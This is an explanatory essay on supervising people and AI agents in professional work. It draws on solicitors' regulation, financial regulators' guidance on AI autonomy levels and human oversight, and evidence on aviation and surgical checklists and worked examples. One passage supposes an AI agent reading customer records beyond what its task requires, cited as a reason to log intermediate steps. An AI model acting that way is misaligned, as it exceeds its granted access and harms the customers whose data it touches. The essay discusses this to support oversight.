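# Checklists, scenarios and shared success criteria for supervising people and AI systems in professional work

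## What does supervising professional work involve, and where do these tools fit?

Supervising professional work means directing, monitoring and correcting what another person or system does, while remaining answerable for it. A solicitor supervises the paralegals who prepare her files, a senior doctor supervises the trainees on a ward, and an audit partner supervises the staff who test a client's accounts. Professionals now also hand parts of their work to AI systems, including AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited human input, using tools such as email or a database.

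Supervisors can use three kinds of written tools: checklists, scenarios and success criteria. A checklist is a short list of items to do or confirm at a set point in the work. A scenario is a described or simulated case that calls for a decision, and it becomes a worked example once someone supplies the answer and the reasons for it. A success criterion states what observable result counts as good enough, and the parties agree on it before the work starts. A firm can use these tools to build much of its supervision framework, which is a written record of what its people may delegate, what they must refer upward, and who checks the work, how and how often. People devised all three tools for supervising other people, so how well they work for that purpose and how much of the benefit carries over to AI systems are separate questions.

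### The steps of supervision

A supervisor decides what to delegate, instructs, monitors, checks, corrects, and answers for the result. These steps overlap in practice, but each can fail on its own, so it helps to consider them separately. Law has clear examples because the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, sets out in *Effective supervision* what it expects at almost every step.

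When deciding what to delegate, a supervisor can let staff handle a whole document but keep the judgement about what it means for the client. In one of the SRA's illustrative cases, a solicitor runs a department that handles small injury claims from road accidents, with three legal executives and five paralegals under her. The staff may draft the letters that instruct medical experts and summarise each expert's report. The solicitor herself decides whether the report is adequate and whether it supports or undermines the claim.

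Instructing means telling people what to do, within what limits, and what to bring back. Escalating means bringing a decision back to the supervisor because it falls outside what she delegated. The SRA allows a supervisor either to give clear instructions on each matter in advance or to set up a standard process and require staff to escalate anything that does not fit it. Either way, the delegation must be explicit, and neither side should rely on assumptions about who is doing what.

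Monitoring and checking are easy to confuse. A supervisor monitors the flow of work by tracking caseloads, how long cases take, settlement values and complaints, and checks a particular piece of work by opening it and judging it. The SRA wants a check to cover whether the legal work is accurate and meets the client's needs, whether the person followed the firm's policies, any ethical or regulatory issues, and whether the file is in order. A rise in complaints can show that something is wrong before anyone knows which letter caused it, while a supervisor who reads one letter at a time can pass each of them and miss a pattern across fifty.

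Correcting means fixing the piece of work and then whatever produced it. A fictional case from the same guidance shows what happens when nobody fixes the cause. Six paralegals at a conveyancing firm used a template to advise buyers on leases from one housing developer. When the developer changed its standard terms, the firm did not update the template, and the paralegals did not know they were also supposed to read the leases. Their supervising partner had never explained how to use the template, made no meaningful check on the advice, looked at current work only when a paralegal asked about a tricky point, and did not investigate when the first clients complained. The wrong advice continued for more than five years, and the fictional tribunal fined the firm £15,000. Better instructions would probably have prevented the error. One careful check of a letter against its lease would have found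 it, and a proper look at the first complaint might have too.

### Delegating the task and keeping the responsibility

The last step, answering for the result, is the only one the supervisor cannot hand over. In English litigation, for example, the Court of Appeal held in March 2026 that a person without authorisation, such as a paralegal, may lawfully perform any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of a solicitor or other authorised lawyer. The solicitor stays responsible for those tasks. As the SRA explains the ruling, "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carrying on" the conduct of litigation means directing and controlling them and being responsible for them. A paralegal could therefore, in principle, perform every task in a lawsuit while the solicitor remained the person carrying it on.

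This holds only while the solicitor actually directs the work. If the paralegal is in practice deciding strategy or making the substantive decisions about the case, the SRA will consider action against the paralegal and, where appropriate, the solicitor and the firm. The solicitor also remains responsible when the person supervised knows more. When a solicitor three years into practice asks about supervising a colleague with twenty years' experience but no authorisation, the SRA answers that the solicitor is responsible and should think hard about whether she can supervise that colleague.

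Regulators have applied the same principle to AI. The SRA requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service that a firm delivers with AI assistance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the active monitoring. However, a professional regulator can pursue a paralegal who oversteps but can't take equivalent action against software. The firm may have a contractual claim against the vendor, but the people who deployed the system answer to the client and the regulator for what it did.

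### Two neighbouring meanings of the word

Supervision overlaps with line management, but the two are different. The SRA treats supervision as a specific legal and regulatory requirement, concerned with whether the firm delivers legal services properly, and line management as a wider role that includes professional development and wellbeing. One person can do both, but a supervisor doesn't have to be a line manager.

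The distinction matters more when some of the workers are software. The FSB's June draft suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to AI agents and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance, published in October 2026, dropped the phrase. CNA reports in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* that the FSB replaced it with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That seems a better starting point. An AI agent's work needs supervising, but the methods used to manage staff won't necessarily work.

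In finance, "supervisor" usually means a public authority that oversees firms. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, uses the term in this sense in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, published in May 2026. *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), the press release as carried by Mondo Visione, describes a version of the toolkit for direct use in on-site examinations and inspections. These examiners check whether a bank has a working system of oversight, but someone inside the bank must check whether a particular report to a client is correct.

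### The choices every arrangement makes

A supervisor must decide how much of the work to review, at which stage, and whether to review it before or after it takes effect.

The SRA ties the amount of supervision to risk. For high-risk work, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes files that the junior did not ask her to look at. Those files matter because people bring forward the work they found difficult, and the mistakes they have not noticed are mostly in the rest.

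Reading a random sample of letters every month will eventually tell a supervisor roughly how good her team's letters are, but it does very little to stop a wrong one from reaching a client. Suppose the team sends 500 letters in a month, ten of them contain a serious error, and she reads 25. Even if she recognises every error she reads, she will on average catch only 5% of the ten, and she has about a 40% chance of seeing any at all. If a single error would do serious harm, she needs to read every letter or find a way to pick out the risky ones.

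Supervisors also choose whether to check during the work or only at the end. For advice or a transaction, the SRA accepts that the finished product may be the only stage the supervisor needs to see, but in more complex matters the supervisor needs to see how the case is going. A check at the end takes less time and lets the reviewer see the whole product, but by then an early mistake may have shaped everything after it. AI agents add another reason to check earlier. The FSB's draft recommends recording an agent's key intermediate steps, including which tools and data it used, partly to spot an agent that reads customer records more widely than the task requires, which an accurate final report might not show.

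The choice between approving an action beforehand and reviewing it afterwards depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. A supervisor can correct an internal note next week, but she can't easily recall a court filing or a payment. Advance approval makes everybody wait for her, so firms tend to reserve it for particular items. Some law firms told the SRA that they list the documents staff must always discuss in draft, such as novel advice or letters to clients about costs. The FSB's draft suggests human approval, or dual authorisation, when an agent's transaction exceeds a set value.

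All of these choices affect how much of the supervisor's time is needed, and so does the span of supervision, which is the number of people or systems she oversees. The SRA warns that when the span is too wide, supervision can become infrequent, reactive or too reliant on formal processes. Checklists and written criteria are formal processes that a firm can use to help a busy supervisor cover more work with limited attention, but it can also use them to hide her inattention.

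### What each tool is for

A supervisor uses a checklist to find out whether someone did a known step, a scenario to work out or teach what to do in cases like the one it describes, and a success criterion to judge whether the result is good enough. She might want all three even for an ordinary errand.

An office manager asks an assistant to book travel for a colleague who is giving a talk in Lisbon at nine on Thursday morning. Her checklist has four items: the name on the ticket matches the passport, the dates match the invitation, the fare is under £400, and the colleague has the confirmation. She also describes a scenario in which the only flight under £400 lands at one in the morning and an earlier one costs £460. In that case the assistant should ask her, because the limit is hers to change. Her success criterion is that the colleague reaches the venue by 8.30 on Thursday after a night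 in a hotel no more than twenty minutes away.

With only the checklist, the assistant can tick all four items and still book a hotel an hour out of town. The manager could add an item about the hotel, and another after the next mishap, but the list would grow and still cover only the steps somebody had thought of. The lease paralegals were in much the same position, because their template, which they followed faithfully, had no instruction to check it against the lease.

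If the assistant has only the success criterion, he knows what a good trip looks like, but he may not notice a misspelt surname until the airport, when the trip has already failed the criterion and it is too late for a cheap fix. He also doesn't know whether he may spend the extra £60. If he has only the scenario, he knows what to do about late flights and fare limits, but he may not see that an overbooked hotel is the same kind of problem, and nothing has prompted him to check the passport.

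The tools also belong to different steps of supervision. The checklist is used for instructing and for checking at a fixed point. The scenario is mainly useful earlier, when the manager is deciding what to delegate and showing where the limits are. The success criterion is part of the instruction and also the standard for the check at the end. Monitoring needs other sources, such as complaints and case data, and the manager remains responsible for the result whatever she has written down.

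### Degrees of human involvement with an AI system

If the assistant is an AI agent, the manager also has to decide how far it may act without her. IOSCO's toolkit defines four levels of autonomy, which a law bulletin on Mondaq describes. Regulators may use the level as one factor in judging the risk that a problem will do harm before a person can notice and correct it.

| Level | What the AI system may do | If the person does nothing |
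|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Makes a recommendation, which the person uses or ignores; cannot act on it alone | Nothing happens |
| Human in the loop | Acts on a recommendation only if a person approves it | Nothing happens |
| Human on the loop | Acts on a recommendation unless a person disapproves | The action goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Acts without human involvement | The action goes ahead |

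At the first level, the travel agent offers three itineraries, and the manager books one of them or something else. At the second, with a human in the loop, the agent fills in the booking and pays once she clicks "approve". At the third, with a human on the loop, it tells her that it will pay at three o'clock unless she stops it. With the human out of the loop, she learns about the booking from the receipt. The biggest change is between the second and third levels, as the last column of the table shows. If the supervisor is distracted or on holiday, the work is delayed at the second level, but at the third every action goes ahead unchecked.

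The terms are not standard, and the differences are large enough to cause trouble. In the FSB's draft, "human-on-the-loop" means that people intervene periodically or only where necessary. Its example is a chatbot that answers routine enquiries and alerts staff only when a customer seems frustrated or when more requests come in than it can handle. Staff have no chance to veto most of its replies, so on IOSCO's wording the chatbot looks closer to out of the loop. In AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, the same phrase means that people watch the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. Two firms could both report a human on the loop when one has somebody at a screen all day and the other has somebody waiting for an alert. A framework that uses these labels ought to specify what happens when the person does nothing.

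Both bodies add "human-in-command", which for the FSB means high-level oversight in which people decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its guardrails. This resembles the first step of supervision, deciding what to delegate, and is compatible with any of IOSCO's levels. A "kill switch", the FSB's term for a mechanism that lets people halt or restrict the system, is also compatible with any of them.

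A level describes what the system has permission to do, but indicates little about how carefully anyone checks its work. A manager who approves forty recommendations a day without reading them is still formally in the loop. This is a realistic worry because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

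The level can vary with what the agent is doing. The manager could let it search for flights unattended, hold a seat unless she objects, and pay only with her approval. According to CNA, the FSB's final guidance similarly calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The £400 limit would be one such trigger for the travel agent.

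## When do checklists prevent errors?

A checklist prevents errors when people would otherwise leave out a step they know how to do, provided they stop and go through the list. The best evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where a missed step can kill someone within minutes. Medical researchers have shown fairly clearly that teams miss fewer steps with a checklist. They still disagree about how many deaths and injuries this prevents, partly because hospitals can record a checklist as complete when staff never read half of it aloud.

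### How a checklist helps

Experienced people forget steps they know well. A nurse who has counted sponges many times can lose her place when the phone rings, and an anaesthetist can assume a colleague on the ward has already given the antibiotic. Both need a reminder while there is still time to act on it, since more training wouldn't help them much.

A checklist also gives a team a reason to stop. Just before an operation, the surgeon, the nurses and the anaesthetist are busy with different tasks, and each may know something the others don't, such as that the patient bled heavily last time. Going through a list together gives them a chance to share it.

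A checklist can also make it easier for junior staff to speak up. A new nurse may not want to tell a senior surgeon that he has forgotten something, but if her job is to read the list aloud, she only has to read the next item and wait for his answer.

A checklist doesn't always have all of these three effects. Someone who ticks off a list silently and alone gets the reminder, but her colleagues don't get a pause or a chance to speak up. None of the three helps much when the step on the list is wrong, or when the decision needs judgement that the list can't supply.

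### What pilots learned

In October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber, stalled and crashed after take-off during a US Army Air Corps test at Wright Field in Ohio, killing two of the five men aboard. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was very experienced, so more training seemed an unlikely remedy. Army pilots instead wrote short lists of what to check at each stage of a flight, and the aircraft went on to serve in large numbers as the B-17. The surgeon Atul Gawande made the story famous in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). It shows that an experienced crew can forget a routine step, but it is weak evidence that checklists prevent such errors, because no comparison group flew without the lists and every pilot now knew about the lock.

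Half a century later, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied for NASA how airline crews actually used their checklists. For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), they watched crews from the cockpit jump seat, interviewed pilots and read accident reports. They found many shortcuts. Some pilots recited the list from memory instead of reading it. Some called out several items at once, and the other pilot answered them all together. Others replied "set" or "checked" without looking at the control. When a radio call interrupted a checklist, the crew had to remember where they had stopped, even though a checklist is meant to reduce reliance on memory.

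A crew can also fail to start the checklist. On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. It crashed just beyond the runway and killed 156 people, two of them on the ground. The taxi checklist included the flaps, but a pilot had to remember to call for it, and neither did. During the taxi they had been dealing with a change of runway and new weather information. An alarm should have warned them about the flaps, but it had no electrical power. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the crew's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause.

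The crew of Delta flight 1141 went through their checklist before taking off from Dallas in 1988. When the flight engineer read out the flaps item, the first officer gave the standard answer for correctly set flaps, as he had probably done on hundreds of flights when it was true. This time the flaps were up, and the plane crashed, killing 14 people.

### Design rules

Most of the advice on designing checklists responds to failures like these.

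The designer has to choose how people will use the list. With a **read-do** list, people read each item and then do it, as with a recipe. This suits emergencies and other rare tasks, when people can't rely on habit. With a **do-confirm** list, people do the work from memory, then stop to check that they did everything. This suits experienced people doing routine work, and it gives them two chances to get each step right.

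A checklist gives the team a second chance to catch a missed step, which helps a lot if the two chances are independent. Suppose a nurse forgets a step one time in 50, and the team fails to notice one time in ten when they go through the list. If the two failures are unrelated, the step gets missed once in 500 operations. In practice they often have the same cause. The rush that made the nurse forget will also make the team hurry through the list, so the rate could be much closer to one in 50.

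A checklist needs a natural pause point, preferably just before a step that people can't take without noticing. The surgical checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has three: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. An instruction to run a checklist "during the taxi" is much vaguer. Degani and Wiener recommended putting the most important items first, in case the checklist is interrupted, and repeating items that may need to change, such as the flap setting after a change of runway.

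A checklist should have few items. Gawande suggests five to nine at each pause point, and thinks that people start taking shortcuts after 60 to 90 seconds. Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, the announcement of the WHO results, says lists should be short, extremely simple and "carefully tested in the real world". A checklist should include only steps that are dangerous to miss and that people do miss, so a surgeon's list doesn't need to mention picking up the scalpel.

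One person must be responsible for reading the list, and another should answer aloud. Degani and Wiener wanted the answer to give the actual value or position, such as "flaps fifteen" rather than "flaps checked", and advised pilots to touch or point to the control as they answered. They also wanted the list to end with an announcement that it was complete, so that nobody had to guess.

A law firm could follow the same rules when a paralegal files a document with a court. The natural pause comes just before she presses "submit". She would read out "deadline", and a colleague would look at the court's order and answer "four o'clock on Friday", not "fine". This may not work as well in an office as in a cockpit. Most of the rules are based on accident reports and experience, and researchers have seldom tested one design against another.

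### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the study that made checklists famous in medicine, compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the WHO's 19-item list. It covered 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards, in cities including Toronto, New Delhi, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff had to confirm aloud, for example, that they had the right patient and the right part of the body, that they had given any antibiotics in the last hour, and that no sponges were missing. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and the proportion with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

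The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps. Teams did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. Even with the checklist, they left out at least one of the six for more than four patients in ten.

The figures for individual hospitals make it harder to say why patients did better. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff did all six measured steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% with it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At a hospital in a poorer country, staff did not complete all six steps for any patient before or after, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Antibiotics probably explain the improvement at the poorer hospital. Staff there gave them correctly to 29.8% of patients before the change and 96.2% after it, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. None of the measured steps can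 explain the improvement at the richer hospital. The team introductions and briefings might, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams did them. The hospital might also have been improving anyway, or have had an unusually bad few months beforehand.

A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures, comparing a three-month period before each hospital adopted its checklist with a three-month period afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

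The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of nearly half, like the one in the WHO study. If the whole drop of 0.06 percentage points were real and due to the checklist, the checklist would have prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period, which would easily justify spending a couple of minutes on it per operation.

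Some of the checklist's supporters overstated the evidence. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, four senior clinicians, two of whom had helped run the WHO study in Toronto, misread the p-value of 0.07 for deaths as 93% confidence that 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. The p-value means that if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference in deaths at least this large about 7% of the time.

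### Did Ontario's hospitals use the list properly?

The critics' main explanation is that Ontario's surgeons ticked the boxes without doing the checks. After June 2010 the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but nobody audited those reports. One of the clinicians writing for Longwoods, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

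According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the study had measured results too early, because even full use of the checklist was unlikely to show an effect within three months. But the eight WHO hospitals resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large improvement, which weakens his objection. If the checklist needs a long time to change a hospital's culture, something else must have produced those early gains.

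The eight hospitals got more help than those in Ontario. Each had a local project leader, support from its administrators and a visit from the main research team. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or other special measure, but the province did not require formal team training.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist for only 39% of operations. Patients with a fully completed checklist had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before it was introduced (an odds ratio of 0.23), while those with a partly completed one did no better (1.16). But staff may leave a checklist unfinished because the patient is bleeding to death, in which case finishing it would not have saved the patient. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

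Staff don't always skip the checklist more often in emergencies. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Shrestha and Medhasi, 2026) examined 100 patient files at a neurosurgical hospital in Nepal. In early 2020, the checklist was missing for four of 19 emergency operations and eight of 31 planned ones, a slightly lower rate for emergencies. In early 2023, it was missing for six of 16 emergency operations and eight of 34 planned ones. With numbers this small, two or three files make a big difference, and a nurse may have misfiled some of the missing checklists.

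### What the Copenhagen cameras recorded

Fidelity is how far people use a tool as its designers intended, rather than just record that they used it, so measuring it requires watching them. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' electronic records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet between August and October 2021. During each operation, a nurse ticked off a 28-item version of the WHO checklist in the patient's record. The records showed 89% of the items as completed, but the researchers who watched the videos counted 47%.

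An item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, so it could fail for several reasons. The table gives examples of each. The sponge count percentages cover only operations with a final check (36 on video and 42 in the records).

| Item | Counted on video | Ticked in the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 100% | 87% | Said aloud every time, not always ticked |
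| Pulse oximeter working | 2% | 80% | Staff checked it but did not say so |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 42% | 100% | Staff counted aloud every time, but often too early |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0% | 96% | If staff mentioned it, they did so before the list called for it |
| Antibiotics needed or not | 11% | 69% | Rarely mentioned; researchers did not check whether patients got them |
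| Team members introduced | 7% | 96% | Rarely done |

The strict scoring explains some of the gap. Giving the teams credit for the oximeter, the anaesthesia machine (another silent check) and the sponge count in every operation would add about nine percentage points to the video figure, by a rough calculation from the item counts, but the figure would still be far below 89%. Silent checking also can't explain the gap in introductions, because people introduce themselves aloud. The records also include six more final checks than the researchers saw on video.

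Silent checks still help, because a patient whose oximeter works is safer whether or not anybody mentions it. But if nobody speaks, the rest of the team can't notice a mistake, and nobody gets a chance to raise a concern. The gynaecologists took part in the first stage of the checklist in only two of the 45 operations. At the final stage, on average, a third of the people in the room were still busy with something else.

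The sample of 45 operations is small but large enough to show a gap this wide, since the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 43–50% for the video and 84–94% for the records. The bigger weakness is that all the operations took place in one room of one hospital, in one specialty and in the daytime, and only one was unplanned. The checklist also appeared only on a computer screen. The gap could be much smaller in a hospital that puts its list on the wall and has the surgeon lead it. Filming more operations in the same room would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't test that possibility. The study is too small to show whether patients suffered, since only eight returned to hospital within 30 days.

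This result is still worrying for a supervisor who sees only the paperwork, because she would think the team had done nearly nine items in ten. She could find out more by watching a few operations that weren't picked for convenience, or by having staff record something harder to fill in without thinking, such as the number of sponges rather than "count complete".

The Copenhagen gap makes the critics' view of Ontario more believable, because a reported 98% could easily include many half-used lists. But it doesn't show that better use would have saved lives in Ontario. If researchers blamed every disappointing result on poor use, no study could count against checklists. They can avoid this by measuring how teams use the list from the start and reporting results for all teams, including those that used it badly.

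### Team training and improvement over time

Hospitals often introduce a checklist together with team training, so it is hard to know which of them helped. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises one of the few direct comparisons, an American study by Bliss and colleagues. Adverse events affected 23.6% of earlier patients, 15.9% of patients whose team had training but did not use the checklist, and 8.2% of patients whose trained team used it. Taken at face value, training and the checklist each helped. But the checklist group had only 73 operations, so 8.2% means six patients, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups.

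Other results count against checklists. de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist. In one British study, staff got a one-day course in teamwork and six weeks of coaching. The complication rate among their patients rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while the rate in a comparison group fell slightly. Only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group from the same period.

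Without a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake a general improvement for an effect of the checklist, because surgery has been getting safer for many reasons. Auckland City Hospital was one of the eight hospitals in the WHO study. A later analysis, which Qaiser and colleagues include, followed about 20,000 of the hospital's patients. After the checklist was introduced, patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital during the 90 days after surgery. But their outcomes had been improving since 2004, several years before anyone there used the checklist.

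The clearest example comes from intensive care units in Michigan, where Peter Pronovost and colleagues tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors put into a large vein. Their checklist covered five practices, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months, according to the original paper, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* But the study had no comparison group, and the checklist was only part of the programme. Units also got carts with the right equipment and regular reports on their infection rates, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step in a non-emergency.

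England then copied the programme and called it Matching Michigan. Intensive care units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in *"Matching Michigan"* (2013) that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days over 20 months. But the fall didn't speed up after staff received training, and infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care also fell over the same period. English hospitals had been working on infections for years, and the programme may have added little to what was already happening, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look successful.

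### Is the effect just smaller than people hoped?

Replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argue that it was never very plausible that a surgical checklist could halve the death rate. Such an effect would be larger than all the steps on the list could have produced together. Earlier research had also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Many of the steps, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been standard in North American hospitals for decades, so the list had less to add there.

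If that is right, checklists should help most where people often miss the steps. The WHO results partly fit this. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, where the fall was not statistically significant. But complications fell by about a third in the richer countries too.

De Jager and colleagues also concluded that the checklist works better in developing countries, but their table of the WHO study's results by country seems to contain a mistake. It attributes one hospital's figures to Jordan, while Haynes and colleagues place that hospital in a high-income country. The pattern may still be real, but that part of the table is not good evidence for it.

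When the Ontario study came out, no randomised trial had shown that the surgical checklist worked. Two trials appeared the following year, and de Jager's team report both. In Norway, researchers introduced the checklist to different surgical units in a random order, so that units still waiting could serve as a comparison. Across 5,295 operations, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be chance. In India, a trial with 700 patients found fewer deaths with the checklist, 5.7% against 10%, but no clear difference in the overall complication rate. The Norwegian trial is probably the best evidence that the checklist prevents harm outside the poorest hospitals. Staff in that trial also received standardised lectures on how to use the checklist, so it tested the checklist and the lectures together.

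The strongest evidence that people miss fewer steps with checklists comes from a trial with simulated emergencies. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the other half. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps from memory and 6% with a checklist, and every team did better with the lists. These were read-do lists for rare events, when memory is least reliable. The researchers gave the lists to teams that knew they were being watched, so the trial shows what checklists can do when people use them, but not how often a team in a real crisis would use one or how many patients would survive because of it.

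The most recent reviews look more favourable than the evidence behind them. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of the 13 studies they included, but that count seems to include any fall at all, even Ontario's. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three earlier reviews that combined results from many studies. All three found roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist, and fewer complications. He rated confidence in all three as critically low because of flaws in their methods, and most of the studies they combined were observational. De Jager's team had declined to combine studies of such uneven quality, and instead counted how many found significant changes. Complications fell significantly in ten of 20 studies and deaths in four of 18, while each rose significantly in one study.

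The checklist probably prevents some complications, especially where staff had often missed important steps. A small reduction in deaths is plausible, but larger studies have not supported the claim that it halves them.

### Too many lists

Each accident or complaint suggests another checklist item, and few people want to be the one who removed an item before the next accident. In *Safety Clutter*, Drew Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term for procedures and paperwork that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Clutter builds up when several forms cover the same thing, when people apply a rule for one risky job to jobs that don't need it, and when instructions include more detail than anybody can use.

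Surgical checklists also grow this way. The original WHO list had 19 items, while Copenhagen's version had 28. Fifteen of those came before anaesthesia, well above Gawande's limit of nine at one pause. But a short list isn't enough by itself. The final stage in Copenhagen had only five items, yet teams skipped it entirely more often than any other stage.

Adding checklists can help, but it may also make staff less likely to complete the ones they already use. In a Norwegian trial, Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (*Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, 2020) added separate lists for before and after surgery to the WHO list, because many complications start outside the operating room. They introduced the lists to three departments in turn, though not in a random order. Staff completed all five pre-surgery lists in only 5.6% of operations, and the share of operations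 with a fully completed WHO list fell from 73.1% to 66.2%. Staff may have had less patience for the old list once they had several new ones, but the mix of patients also changed, with many more neurosurgery cases in the later period, and that may explain the fall instead.

Even so, the researchers conclude that the extra lists helped. The proportion of operations with complications rose from 14.7% to 16.5%, but after adjusting for the type of surgery, the patients' health and the trend over time, they estimated that the odds of complications were 27% lower with the new lists (confidence interval 2% to 46% lower). This result counters the complaint about clutter, because the new lists covered risks that the WHO list did not. But it depends heavily on the adjustment being right, since the unadjusted complication rate went up.

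Supporters also point out that the surgical list takes only a couple of minutes, and González Mariño notes that researchers have not reported any harm from checklists, though he adds that studies with bad results may have gone unpublished. One possible harm would be hard to detect. A surgeon who sees the antibiotics box ticked may believe someone has already checked them and be less likely to ask, which could leave the patient worse off than with no list.

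Making a checklist compulsory can make people more likely to tick boxes without doing the checks. A hospital that must publish how often its surgical checklists are completed has a good reason to do this, as does a nurse who can't close a record until every box is filled in. Leape thought that regulators probably shouldn't have made surgical checklists mandatory yet, because their value was still disputed and most hospitals were struggling to introduce them. Clinicians writing for Longwoods preferred Scotland's approach, which combined the checklist with a local champion in every hospital and continuing support and monitoring. They credit this approach with a fall in deaths after surgery, though Scotland had no comparison group.

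Supervisors can keep their lists short by asking when each item last caught an error and what would happen if everybody missed it. Pilots confirm the flap setting before every take-off, even though it is almost always correct, because a single miss can kill everyone on board. Repeating the check after a change of runway is also justified. But if an item has caught nothing in two years and a miss would waste ten minutes of someone's time, the supervisor can take it off the list.

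## What do scenarios and worked examples add?

Besides following a checklist, juniors have to notice when a case is unusual, choose between two things the client wants, and decide whether to interrupt their supervisor. A checklist can include "escalate anything unusual", but that helps only juniors who can already tell what is unusual. Similarly, even a good emergency checklist helps only after someone has worked out which emergency it is.

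Scenarios can help with these decisions because they describe a whole situation, including details that turn out not to matter. Supervisors can use them to teach judgement, to test it, or to show what a vague rule means in borderline cases, where sensible people would read it differently. One scenario can't easily do all three. For example, once a team has discussed the right answer to a case, supervisors can no longer use that case to test whether anyone on the team could have found the answer.

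### Worked examples for beginners

Research on worked examples began with school algebra. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students alternate between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one, while others solved every equation themselves. The students with worked examples finished the learning stage faster. They also solved test problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but only when the problems had the same structure as the ones they had studied.

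Research on chess helped inspire the idea, according to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. It suggested that experts rely heavily on patterns they have learned. A beginner searching for any way to solve a problem has little attention left to notice what kind of problem it is. If she reads a solution first, she can concentrate on the pattern.

Worked examples help people less once they know the pattern. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices about electrical relay circuits. Worked examples helped the apprentices most at the start, but once they had more experience, they learned more by solving problems themselves. A supervisor could therefore give a new paralegal several cases with the answers and reasons, and give a third-year paralegal only the facts, showing him the answer after he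 has committed to his own.

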